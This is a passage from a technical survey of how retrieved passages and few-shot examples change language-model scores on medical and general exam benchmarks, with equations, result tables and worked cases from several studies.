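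InstructGPT could choose the right answer despite faulty reasoning. In one question, a boy injures his knee in a football match, and the physical examination indicates a torn posterior cruciate ligament. InstructGPT diagnosed a torn medial collateral ligament instead but still chose the correct option.

These percentages are rough, partly because one person did all the marking. Only 32% of the chains ended in a right answer, compared with about 46% for these prompts on the whole exam, so the sample contained more failures than usual. The chains were also not independent, since the 30 that the team published come from only ten questions, with three wordings of the instruction for each. The faults in a written chain may also differ from what actually led the model to its answer.

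Even so, the counts give some indication of when retrieval could help. Two of the published questions show the difference between a missing fact and a failure of reasoning.

In one exam question, a 17-year-old with severe acne starts taking combined contraceptive pills, and the question asks which condition the pills make less likely. The answer is ovarian cancer. In one chain of thought, the model wrote that the pills lower the risk of ovarian, cervical and breast cancer, and then picked breast cancer. In another, it rejected all four options. A sentence from a reference book on the pill and ovarian cancer would have answered the question, if the search had found it instead of passages about acne.

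In the other, the model has to calculate a dose of amoxicillin. The target concentration is 2 mg per litre, the body clears 15 litres per hour, 75% of each dose reaches the blood, and the patient takes the drug every 12 hours:

dose = 2 × 15 × 12 ÷ 0.75 = 480 mg

In one step-by-step answer, the model began with the correct relation between dose, concentration and clearance. It then made an algebra mistake, divided by two because the patient takes two doses a day, got 26.67 mg, and chose the 240 mg option. A passage containing the formula would have repeated what the model had already written.

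Of the 34 wrong chains, 25 had a knowledge fault. Looking up medical facts would probably not have corrected the other 9. Only 5 of the 34 had no reasoning error, so at most 5 had only a knowledge fault and at least 20 had both kinds of fault. How many of those with both a passage could have fixed depends on whether the bad reasoning followed from the missing fact, and Liévin and colleagues note that the two kinds were often hard to separate.

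With step-by-step prompts, InstructGPT got about 54% of MedQA questions wrong. If the annotated sample were typical, a knowledge error would have played a part in about 40 of those 54 points, yet adding retrieved passages raised the average score by only 0.3 points. The experiment does not show whether the collection, the search or the model's use of the passages limited the gain. Liévin and colleagues pointed to their simple search and the small number of passages in each prompt. They proposed stronger search methods, a more complete collection than Wikipedia, and retrieving many more passages and reranking them before the model answers.

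## What retrieved passages do to exam scores

In the 2022 tests by Liévin and colleagues, Wikipedia passages raised some exam scores by one to three points and lowered another by almost six. Any such change is a net effect, because the passages lead a model to correct some wrong answers and abandon some right ones.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

The net effect on accuracy is

net change = (1 − a) × r − a × h

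where a is the closed-book accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers that the passages repair, and h is the share of right answers that they spoil. The equation holds by definition, because it only counts questions.

Suppose passages repair 15% of wrong answers (r) and spoil 5% of right ones (h). A model with a closed-book accuracy (a) of 50% gains 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.05, or 5 points. A model that starts at 90% loses 3 points, because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to lose. The two effects cancel out when a = r ÷ (r + h), which is 75% here. Real models differ in r and h as well as in a. A strong model may be better at ignoring a bad passage, but its remaining wrong answers may be harder to repair.

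Most studies publish only the two accuracies, which are not enough to work out r and h. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, also gives the counts for two small models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, on the full MedQA test set. Gemma 3 4B is a general model with 4 billion weights, and MedGemma 4B is a version of it trained further on medical material. The passages, usually three per question, came from the explanations in MedMCQA's training set.

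| | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without passages | 591 of 1,273 (46.4%) | 678 of 1,273 (53.3%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 156 of 682 (22.9%) | 124 of 595 (20.8%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 145 of 591 (24.5%) | 148 of 678 (21.8%) |
| Net change | +11 questions (+0.9 points) | −24 questions (−1.9 points) |

Gemma 3's answers changed from wrong to right or right to wrong on 301 questions, almost a quarter of the exam, for a net gain of 11 correct answers. The net changes for Gemma 3 and MedGemma are both small enough to be due to chance. The break-even accuracy is about 48% for Gemma 3, which started just below it, and about 49% for MedGemma, which started just above it.

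Random sampling caused few of these switches, because Buskila asked every question three times and each model gave the same answer more than 99% of the time. But the instructions also differed slightly between the two prompts, so the passages may not have caused every switch.

A repaired answer does not prove that the passage contained the right information. Suppose the extra text merely confuses a model, so that it guesses at random on a share c of the questions. On a four-option exam, it then repairs c ÷ 4 of its wrong answers and spoils 3c ÷ 4 of its right ones, and the equation becomes

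net change = c × (0.25 − a)

This kind of confusion pulls a score towards the 25% expected from guessing, so the most accurate models lose the most points. If it caused all of Gemma 3's changes from right to wrong answers, about a third of its changes from wrong to right would be lucky guesses.

### Medical exams

In early 2024, Xiong and colleagues tested six models on their MIRAGE questions. Their software, MedRAG, puts retrieved passages before the question and prompts the model to reason step by step. They compared this with the same kind of prompt without passages. They searched four collections together: 23.9 million abstracts from PubMed (an index of biomedical research), the clinical reference StatPearls, Wikipedia, and the 18 textbooks that Jin and colleagues had gathered for MedQA.

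MIRAGE has three sets of exam questions and two sets of questions about research findings. The research sets are PubMedQA, with its abstracts withheld, and BioASQ, which has yes-or-no questions. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after adding 32 passages.

| Model | MMLU, medical subjects | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −2.2 | −1.2 | −3.2 | +31.0 | +8.3 |
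| GPT-3.5 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +31.4 | +16.0 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | +1.8 | −4.1 | +0.1 | +32.4 | +10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | −2.8 | −2.9 | +0.5 | +8.2 | +12.8 |
| MEDITRON 70B | +0.5 | −2.1 | +5.9 | +3.0 | +8.4 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | +0.4 | −1.8 | +1.7 | +0.2 | +2.1 |

The study reports an improvement of up to 18%, which is the relative gain in GPT-3.5's average score. That score rose by 10.9 points, from 60.7% to 71.6%. The two research sets account for 87% of the rise. On the three exams, GPT-3.5 gained an average of 2.3 points.

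The research questions suit retrieval unusually well because PubMed contains the article behind each PubMedQA question, and the search ranked that article's abstract first for 79.6% of the questions. GPT-4 also had a lot of room to improve. Without passages, it scored 39.6% on PubMedQA, less than it would have scored by always answering "yes".

Few exam questions have a single source that gives the answer. Five of the six models did worse on MedQA with retrieved passages, though most of these losses are only one or two times the standard error of the scores. GPT-4, the most accurate model without passages, lost points on all three exams. Its 3.2-point loss on MedMCQA, equal to about 135 questions, is harder to attribute to chance.

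The best collection depended on the questions. GPT-3.5 scored highest on MedQA (67.5%) with passages from StatPearls, and highest on the medical MMLU questions (76.7%) with passages from the textbooks. But the textbooks lowered its BioASQ score from 74.3% to between 55.5% and 61.3%, depending on the search method. Textbooks seldom report individual research findings, so the search may have returned passages on the right topic that did not contain the answer.

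Scores also depended on the number of passages. When Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the exams, it did worse with a handful of passages than with none, but its scores improved as they added more, up to about 32. On PubMedQA, a single passage was enough, and adding more lowered the score.

Retrieval did somewhat better in a later benchmark, *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026), which tested eight models with eight passages per question and a prompt that asked each model to review and refine its answer. With passages, MedQA scores rose from 86.5% to 89.3% for GPT-4o and from 61.5% to 67.3% for GPT-3.5, but fell from 54.1% to 53.6% for Llama 3 70B. On the medical MMLU questions, six of the eight models scored slightly lower with passages.

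Li and Zhu also compared six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The benefit of retrieval on MedQA and PubMedQA grew slightly with size. They attribute this to larger models being better at using the passages in their reasoning. If so, larger models would have a higher r or a lower h in the equation, by enough to make up for having fewer wrong answers to repair.

It is safer not to count their scores for MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA as independent evidence. Of these 20 scores, 15 match those of Xiong and colleagues to within 0.1 points, even though the two teams report different search methods, numbers of passages and sampling settings.

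In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five downloadable models with 7 to 72 billion weights and gave each five passages per question. They searched four collections: PubMed, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers (questions and answers from the public) and HealthCareMagic (patients' questions with doctors' replies). In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, the average score on MedQA, MedMCQA and medical MMLU questions was lower with passages than without. Mistral 7B lost between 3.4 and 7.1 points. The largest gain was half a point, for Llama 3.1 70B with PubMed.

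In these tests, models scored about as well with passages from Yahoo Answers, where anyone could post, as with research abstracts from PubMed. This suggests that the models were probably making little use of what the passages said.

The closed-book scores in this study are surprisingly high, though. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.8% on MedMCQA, 11 points more than GPT-4 scored in MIRAGE. Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.9% on MedQA here but 55.6% in Li and Zhu's tests. That 26-point gap is far larger than any effect of retrieval on a medical exam described so far, so it makes more sense to compare scores within a study than between studies.

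Better searching may also help. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that textbook passages can significantly improve MedQA scores. The best system rewrote the question before searching, then used a second model to rank the results by relevance. Medical models made better use of the passages than general ones, but in Buskila's experiment the medical model was the one that lost points.

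### A much larger collection

Poor results with Wikipedia or a few textbooks might only mean that the collection lacked the right material. Lyu and colleagues tested this with CompactDS, their collection of 380 billion words. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it from 894 billion words to 172 billion, keeping mainly text that a classifier rated as educational. They then added books, research papers, mathematics, computer code, question-and-answer forums, Wikipedia and educational text taken from PDFs.

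Their main test model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved on exams that other researchers had thought retrieval could not help with. With ten passages it went from 68.9% to 75.3% on MMLU and from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU-Pro. The gain on GPQA was smaller, from 29.9% to 32.4%, or about 11 questions. The MMLU-Pro scores show where the improvement came from:

| Passages given to Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|
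| None | 39.8% |
| 3 from PubMed | 40.7% |
| 3 from an older copy of Wikipedia | 41.9% |
| 3 from educational text | 47.4% |
| 3 from all sources, first search stage only | 47.7% |
| 10 from all sources, first search stage only | 50.1% |
| 10 from all sources, both search stages | 53.1% |

Most sources barely helped on their own. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the older copy of Wikipedia added 0.7 points and PubMed added 0.1. Educational text was an exception on MMLU-Pro, where it did almost as well alone as all the sources combined. Mathematical text was the best single source for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The combined collection did well across more subjects than any single source, and much of its remaining advantage on MMLU-Pro came from using more passages and a better search.

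Most of the second search stage's benefit came from its stronger encoder. When Lyu and colleagues used the first stage's encoder for both stages, the average score did not improve.

The headline figures make the gains look larger than they are. The "33%" improvement on MMLU-Pro is a relative gain, equal to 13.3 points. The team also reported the best of several settings for each benchmark, such as three passages for one and ten for another. This favours retrieval slightly, because the closed-book prompt was tested in only one setting. When the team used ten passages and both search stages for every benchmark, the average score rose by 6.8 points, from 48.3% to 55.1%. The 36.3% relative gain reported for the physics questions in GPQA also appears to be a mistake, because the scores in the same table, 26.7% and 33.2%, give a gain of 24.3%.

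Other models also improved on MMLU-Pro. Mistral 7B gained 10.2 points, Qwen3 8B gained 11.2, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B gained 7.6, from 57.8% to 65.4%. But passages lowered the 70B model's GPQA scores in all three subjects, by 2.2 points in physics, 5.1 in biology and 5.4 in chemistry. It had started far ahead of the 8B model, scoring 64.2% in physics without passages compared with 26.7%, so it had many more right answers that could change to wrong ones.

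Lyu and colleagues also replaced their collection, CompactDS, with Google Search. They downloaded the ten pages or PDFs that Google returned for each question, split them into pieces and gave the model the best three. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.8% on MMLU-Pro this way, compared with 53.1% using CompactDS. Part of that gap comes from the number of passages, but the model still scored 49.1% with three passages from CompactDS. Many websites also blocked the downloads, which put Google at a disadvantage. Web search was better for finding PDFs, a common format for lecture notes and worked problem sets, because CompactDS contains few PDFs.

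Much of the useful text never reached the prompt. In one experiment, researchers took 100 retrieved passages per question and kept the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 63.1% on MMLU-Pro, more than the 70B model scored without passages. This method can't be used in a real test because it needs the answer key, and it may select passages that push the model towards the right letter by accident. Still, the result suggests that choosing passages better could add several points.

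### Searching the model's own training text

CompactDS contains the kinds of text that developers train models on, so much of it was probably in Llama's training data. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) studied this overlap in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five models from scratch, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion weights, and then let each one search the datasets it was trained on during the test.

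| Model size | MMLU without passages | MMLU with passages | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion weights | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The multiplier estimates how much more training computation a model would need to reach the same score without passages. To calculate it, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to the five closed-book scores:

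accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)))

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and C₀ is 2.48 × 10²². The smallest model used 5.64 × 10²¹ operations and scored 60.6% with passages. The curve reaches 60.6% at 2.98 × 10²² operations, which is 5.3 times as many.

The average multiplier is 4.9, but it falls to 2.9 for the largest model. The 2.9 is the least certain figure because the largest model scored higher with passages than any model in the experiment did closed-book, so calculating it required extending the curve well beyond the data.

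A model can benefit from text it has already trained on because training does not store documents word for word. Each document changes the weights only slightly, so the model may be unable to recall a fact that appears in only a few documents. Even the largest model went through less than one full pass of the main web collection. When the prompt includes a passage, the model can read the exact wording instead of having to recall it. Fang and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may also give the model more opportunity to process the question.

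The smallest model's score rose from 48.7% to 58.6% when it could search only the exact documents it was trained on, and to 60.6% when it could search the full collection. Documents it had already seen were enough for about 10 of the 12 points it gained, so unseen text was not the main cause.

The multiplier averaged 9.3 for MMLU's "Other" category, which includes most of its medical subjects, 6.2 for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and only 2.5 for the humanities. The smallest model's largest gain in a single subject was 21.1 points, in medical genetics. Its high school physics score rose by 16.9 points, but by only 5.7 when the search was limited to a sample about the size of the model's training text, so the full gain may have depended on documents the model had not seen.

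The team then ran the same kind of search for Llama 3.1 8B, using step-by-step prompts. Its MMLU score rose from 71.6% to 77.7% with retrieval and reranking, and to 75.3% with majority voting alone. Using both gave 81.0%, close to the 81.4% expected from adding the two gains. Giving each vote a different selection of passages raised the score to 82.1%.

Models trained on DCLM, a filtered web collection, had scored about 10 points higher on MMLU than models trained on another collection, FineWeb-Edu. But Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same with passages retrieved from either collection, at 76.4% with DCLM and 76.6% with FineWeb-Edu.

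### Distraction by irrelevant passages

Extra text can lower a score even when the prompt already states the answer. Hevia, Arredondo and Kumar (2025), in *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor*, gave very small models MMLU biology questions and a sentence stating the correct letter. They then repeated the test with two textbook passages added to the prompt.

| Model | Correct letter only | Correct letter and two passages |
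|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 135 million weights | 91.6% | 26.7% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million weights | 74.9% | 40.3% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights | 95.8% | 73.1% |

The prompt already contained the answer, so missing knowledge cannot explain the drop. The models failed to use one sentence among several hundred extra tokens. When the prompt didn't include the correct letter, the same kind of passages lowered the largest model's score from 41.0% to 33.0%. The two smaller models already scored below chance, and their scores barely changed.

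In another experiment, Hevia and colleagues built the search collection from the MMLU questions and their answers. The 1.7-billion-weight model scored 58.8% when it received only the closest match, which should usually have been the test question itself. Adding the second-closest match, normally a different question with a different answer, cut the score to 30.8%.

These models are tiny by current standards, but retrieved text can distract larger ones too. Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model classified every search method's results as sufficient to answer. Passages found by BM25 raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 41% to 66% but lowered Qwen2.5 72B's from 38% to 35%. When they mixed 20 unrelated documents in with the useful ones, Llama's score dropped to 26%, and all five models did worse than with no passages, whichever search method had found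 the useful ones.

With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance, but a 40-point drop is far too large for that. Typical exam prompts are less extreme, because searches are meant to return passages that are at least on the right topic. But the BioASQ results with textbooks suggest that models may find passages on the right topic that lack the answer harder to ignore than unrelated ones.

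Fang and colleagues view retrieval more favourably. Adding passages changed 28.1% of their smallest model's MMLU answers, while roughly doubling the model's size changed 39.7%. They infer that when retrieval fails to help, the model is mostly ignoring the passages, not being misled by them. These percentages are not enough to support that inference, because they don't distinguish answers that went from wrong to right from those that went from right to wrong. In Buskila's experiment, the two kinds of change were about equally common.

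### Passages that contain a wrong answer

A passage can also be relevant but false. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how often five models follow such passages on 700 MMLU questions. They wrote a short document for every question in MMLU's test set, then made copies with four kinds of damage. Each question's prompt contained five documents.

The undamaged documents contain the exam question, its options and the letter of the correct answer. Given these documents, every model scored between 98.6% and 100%. Those scores measure the ability to copy an answer, so they are weak evidence of how much ordinary reference text would help.

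The table gives each model's accuracy, averaged over mild, moderate and obvious versions of each kind of damage.

| Documents in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Undamaged | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Wrong answer in place of the right one | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
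| Right answer, then a contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Errors in numbers | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Off-topic sentences added | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |

Replacing the right answer in the documents with a wrong one lowered scores the most for four of the five models. The equation gives the minimum share of a model's right answers that the documents turned wrong. Qwen3 32B fell 53.2 points below its closed-book score of 83.1%, so at least 64% of its right answers became wrong, and more if any of its wrong answers became right. The minimum for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5%.

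Closed-book accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a model resisted false documents. Qwen3 scored 4.5 points higher than Opus without documents but 44.8 points lower with false ones.

Off-topic sentences did little harm, but this does not show that irrelevant passages are harmless, because each damaged document still stated the correct answer and contained only two or three extra sentences. The experiments by Hevia and colleagues and by Nourbakhsh and colleagues added much more text.

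Yang and colleagues also let the search draw on all the documents at once. About 79% of the documents it returned were damaged, yet Opus scored 95.0% and Llama 74.7%, both above their closed-book scores. The models could often find the right answer when at least one of the five documents was correct or had only minor damage.

The closed-book scores may be too low. Llama 3.1 8B got 42.3% on this sample of MMLU, while Lyu and colleagues measured 68.9% and Fang and colleagues 71.6% on MMLU as a whole. One possible cause is the scoring rule, which takes the first letter from A to D in the response and could misread an answer that begins with the word "A". Documents that state the answer may also make the model more likely to reply with just a letter, which would exaggerate the benefit of retrieval.

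### Reasoning models

Passages that contain wrong answers can still lower the score of a model trained to reason at length. DeepSeek R1, one such model, scored 77.1% without documents and 50.4% with documents that contained a wrong answer. It could check the documents against what it had learned in training, but the prompt did not include a warning that they might be false.

Good passages can still help such models. Lyu and colleagues tested QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. It scored 58.1% without passages and 63.1% with passages from either CompactDS or Google Search, a gain of ten questions. Search-o1, a system in which QwQ decides when to search and what to look for, scored 63.6%, one question more.

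The medical comparisons by Xiong and colleagues, Li and Zhu, Buskila, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues included no reasoning models, so their results may not apply to them. The best models already score near the maximum on exams like MedQA, so by the equation they have little to gain from passages. A model with 95% closed-book accuracy gets about 64 of the 1,273 questions wrong. If passages corrected a fifth of those, it would gain 13 questions, but it would lose as many if passages also made just over 1% of its right answers wrong.

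## Fixed, random and retrieved few-shot examples

Evaluators can also search for few-shot examples to add to a prompt, but many exam tests use no search. *SConU* (2025), a study of uncertainty in language models, picked three solved questions at random for each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro and put the same three before every test question in that subject. Liévin and colleagues also used fixed examples on MedQA.

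### What an example can convey

An example can show the model the answer format, the range of possible answers or a style of reasoning. It can also contain a fact that helps with the test question. Researchers have tested which of these matters by corrupting one part of the examples and leaving the rest unchanged.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a case where few-shot examples helped mainly by showing the answer format. They tested instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and asked for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box. Common testing software ignored the box and took the last number in the output, so it marked some correct zero-shot answers wrong. Adding eight solved examples raised the scores, but the zero-shot prompt scored even higher once the team changed the software to read the box.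 They also replaced the questions and reasoning in the examples with "xxx". Some of the benefit remained when each example still ended with "So the answer is ...", but it disappeared when they removed that phrase too.

The answers in the examples may not need to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples. Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random choices from the possible answers lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions and 2.6 points on classification.

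Some random answers are right by chance, so the team also tried examples whose answers were all wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of having examples. On classification it lost nearly 10 points. Other kinds of damage did more harm:

| Change to the examples | What it removes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random English words as answers | The range of possible answers | 5 to 16 points lower than with random answers, when the model predicts the answer directly |
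| Unrelated sentences as questions | The kind of text to expect | 3 to 16 points lower in most tests |
| Questions without answers, or answers without questions | The question-and-answer format | About as bad as having no examples, or worse |

The multiple-choice answers in these tests were words such as "bolts" or "screws", not letters. Examples probably help less when the exam prompt already asks for a letter from A to D.

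Some results differ greatly from the averages. On one set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite later work by Kim and colleagues, who found that reversing the labels substantially lowered classification scores.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh tested few-shot examples that include written reasoning. Giving each example the reasoning from a different example seriously hurt performance, while putting wrong equations into the reasoning hurt it much less. This suggests that the reasoning has to fit its question but does not have to be entirely correct.

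The effect of facts is harder to isolate, because an example with a useful fact usually resembles the test question in other ways too. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, gave GPT-3 either the 10 solved questions most similar to the test question or the 10 least similar. Both sets came from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions that people had typed into Google. On 100 test questions, GPT-3 scored 46% with the most similar examples and 31% with the least similar. The format was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the content. When the team enlarged the pool of solved questions, scores rose with retrieved examples but barely changed with random ones, as one would expect if a larger pool is more likely to contain a relevant fact.

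### Order and label bias

Early studies found that the order of the examples could greatly affect accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label others. Changing only the order of the four examples raised its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

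They traced much of this to two biases in the model's answers. Majority label bias is a tendency to repeat the most common answer in the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

To correct for such biases, the team replaced the test review with a meaningless text such as "N/A" and measured how far the model leaned towards each label. They then divided that lean out:

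adjusted score(label) = p(label | examples, test review) ÷ p(label | examples, "N/A")

With one pair of examples, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Suppose it gives a real review a 60% chance. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.60 ÷ 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 ÷ 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. This correction, called contextual calibration, raised accuracy by up to 30 points.

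Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found no order of few-shot examples that worked well in general. One order of four reviews gave 88.7% accuracy with a 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with a version about half that size. They also ranked all 24 possible orders by accuracy for GPT-3 at 2.7 billion and at 175 billion weights, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.05.

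The larger GPT-3 model's scores varied less than the smaller one's on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation was 10.7 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger one. But the larger model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points when it had to separate subjective sentences from objective ones.

Order mattered much less in the factual-question tests by Liu and colleagues. They tried five orders of the same retrieved examples on Natural Questions, and all the scores fell between 41.6% and 42.8%. This may be partly because the answers vary from example to example, so the model has no single label to repeat. *Order Matters* (2025) compared the effect of changing the order with the effect of changing the examples. It found that order still matters and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

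These experiments used text classification, where the label has a meaning. On a multiple-choice exam, the same biases would favour a letter. In the one-example prompt shown earlier, the example about the child with soft bones ends with the answer D, so a model with recency bias would lean towards D on the sailor question, whose answer is B. Fixed examples bias the model towards the same letter on every question, while the bias from retrieved examples changes between questions because their answer letters change.

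### How an evaluator retrieves examples

The evaluator starts with a pool of solved questions, usually the benchmark's training set. BM25 or an embedding search uses the test question, without its answer, as the query and returns the k most similar questions in the pool. The evaluator then puts these questions and their answers in the prompt before the test question.

The pool of examples can come from outside the benchmark being tested. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveys 22 studies of retrieved examples. Some mixed the training sets of many tasks into one pool, borrowed solved questions from a related task, or had a language model answer unsolved questions and kept the answers that most of its attempts agreed on.

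Teams also differ on how to order the examples. Liu and colleagues put the example most similar to the test question first by default, although the reverse order did slightly better on one of their three question sets. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, put the most similar example last, right before the test question, and included as many examples as would fit in the model's input.

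The best number of examples depends on the task. In the tests by Min and colleagues, accuracy rose little beyond eight examples. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 kept improving up to 64. *MMRAG* (2025) used random examples on biomedical text and found that going from one example to ten helped Llama 2 7B find gene names but not drug interactions.

### Random, BM25, embedding and trained search

A question that looks similar is not always a useful example, so some teams train the search on what actually helps. Rubin and colleagues called their method EPR. For each training question, BM25 finds 50 candidate examples, and a language model then scores each one:

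score(e) = p(correct answer | example e, training question)

The team labeled the five candidates that make the correct answer most probable as good examples and the five that make it least probable as bad ones. It then trained two encoders to tell them apart, using the same loss function as DPR.

Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, extended this idea in a system called LLM-R. They first trained a slower model to predict which examples help, then trained a fast encoder to imitate it. They repeated the process with candidates the new encoder had found.

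The table shows results from both studies, in percent. SBERT is a general-purpose encoder that was not trained specifically to choose examples. The first two rows use GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights, and the others use LLaMA 7B with eight examples.

| Task | No examples | Random | BM25 | SBERT | EPR | LLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREAK (questions into steps) | – | 1.7 | 26.0 | 21.6 | 31.9 | – |
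| MTOP (commands into formal queries) | – | 7.3 | 52.9 | 48.7 | 64.2 | – |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 39.8 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 58.4 | 68.4 | 82.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.0 | 60.0 | 59.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 35.6 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 42.8 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 41.6 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Average of 30 tasks | 44.9 | 57.9 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 66.5 |

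The largest gains are on semantic parsing tasks such as BREAK and MTOP, which involve translating ordinary language into a formal query or program. A random example rarely shows the structure of the correct answer, while a similar one often contains nearly the whole answer except for the names. On MTOP, 84.5% of the model's outputs had the same structure as one of the examples. Of these, 71.6% were correct, compared with 23.4% of the rest, though questions with no close match in the pool may also have been harder.

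Multiple-choice exams have no such structure to copy, and the gains on the three science exams were much smaller. BM25 did not beat random selection by more than chance could explain on any of them. SBERT beat random selection by 1.6 to 3.1 points. E5, another general-purpose encoder, had the best score on ARC-Challenge, 44.6%, so LLM-R's special training gave no clear advantage there. On ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, having any examples mattered far more than how the team chose them.

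These exam results come from LLaMA 7B, a weak base model by current standards. The team scored each option by the probability of its text, because asking the model for a letter worked much worse. The pool contained 6.3 million examples from many tasks, so BM25 may have done badly partly because it returned examples from the wrong task.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, this time with lettered options. Averaged over all tasks, LLM-R beat BM25 by only 0.4 points, 75.1% to 74.7%. It led by 4.0 points on the group made up of the two ARC exams and Natural Questions. They did not test GPT-3.5 with random examples.

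Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3 on tasks other than multiple-choice exams. Retrieved examples raised the Natural Questions score from 28.6% to as much as 41.6%, and accuracy on film reviews from 88.0% to as much as 93.4%. Results depended on the encoder used to retrieve the examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, random selection scored 59.2%, while retrieval scored 57.5% with one encoder and 62.4% with another.

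Retrieved examples do not always beat random ones, so the conclusion in Luo and colleagues' survey that they have consistently beaten random and fixed examples is too strong. In the LLM-R study, retrieving examples with BM25 scored 64.5% on a set of pronoun puzzles, about ten points below the 74.4% for random selection. The survey mostly covers tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis, semantic parsing and writing code, and it does not list professional exams among its categories. Medprompt does retrieve examples for medical exams, but it combines them with several other changes.

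### A helpful neighbour and a misleading one

In one ARC-Easy case from the LLM-R study, the retrieved example nearly reveals the answer. The test question is "What is the major cause of seasonal changes?", and the answer is the tilt of the Earth's axis. The top retrieved example is a question about what occurs as a result of the Earth's tilt, with the answer "seasonal changes in the climate", so the model only has to reverse cause and effect.

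This kind of help also explains some of the success on Natural Questions. In one test question, GPT-3 had to name the garden that served as the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence. With random examples, it answered the Shalimar gardens. The retrieved examples included a question about the same garden, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture", and with these GPT-3 correctly answered the Persian gardens.

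Copying the answer of the most similar solved question, without using a language model, scored 24.0% on Natural Questions. Wang and colleagues noticed that some test questions reword training questions, so part of the gain from retrieval on this dataset is closer to looking up the answer than to learning from an example.

A neighbour can also point the wrong way. Take the sailor with bleeding gums again, and suppose the pool contains these two invented questions:

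| Question in the pool | Answer |
|---|---|
| A sailor kept below deck for months has aching bones. Which nutrient is lacking? | Vitamin D |
| A student living on tea and toast bruises easily, and old scars have reopened. What is the treatment? | Vitamin C |

The student in the second question has scurvy, the same disease as the sailor with bleeding gums, so that question contains the useful fact. But it shares almost no words with the test question. The question about aching bones shares "sailor", "months", "nutrient" and "lacking", so BM25 ranks it first. If k is 1, the only example in the prompt is a very similar case whose answer is vitamin D, which is one of the wrong options in the test question.

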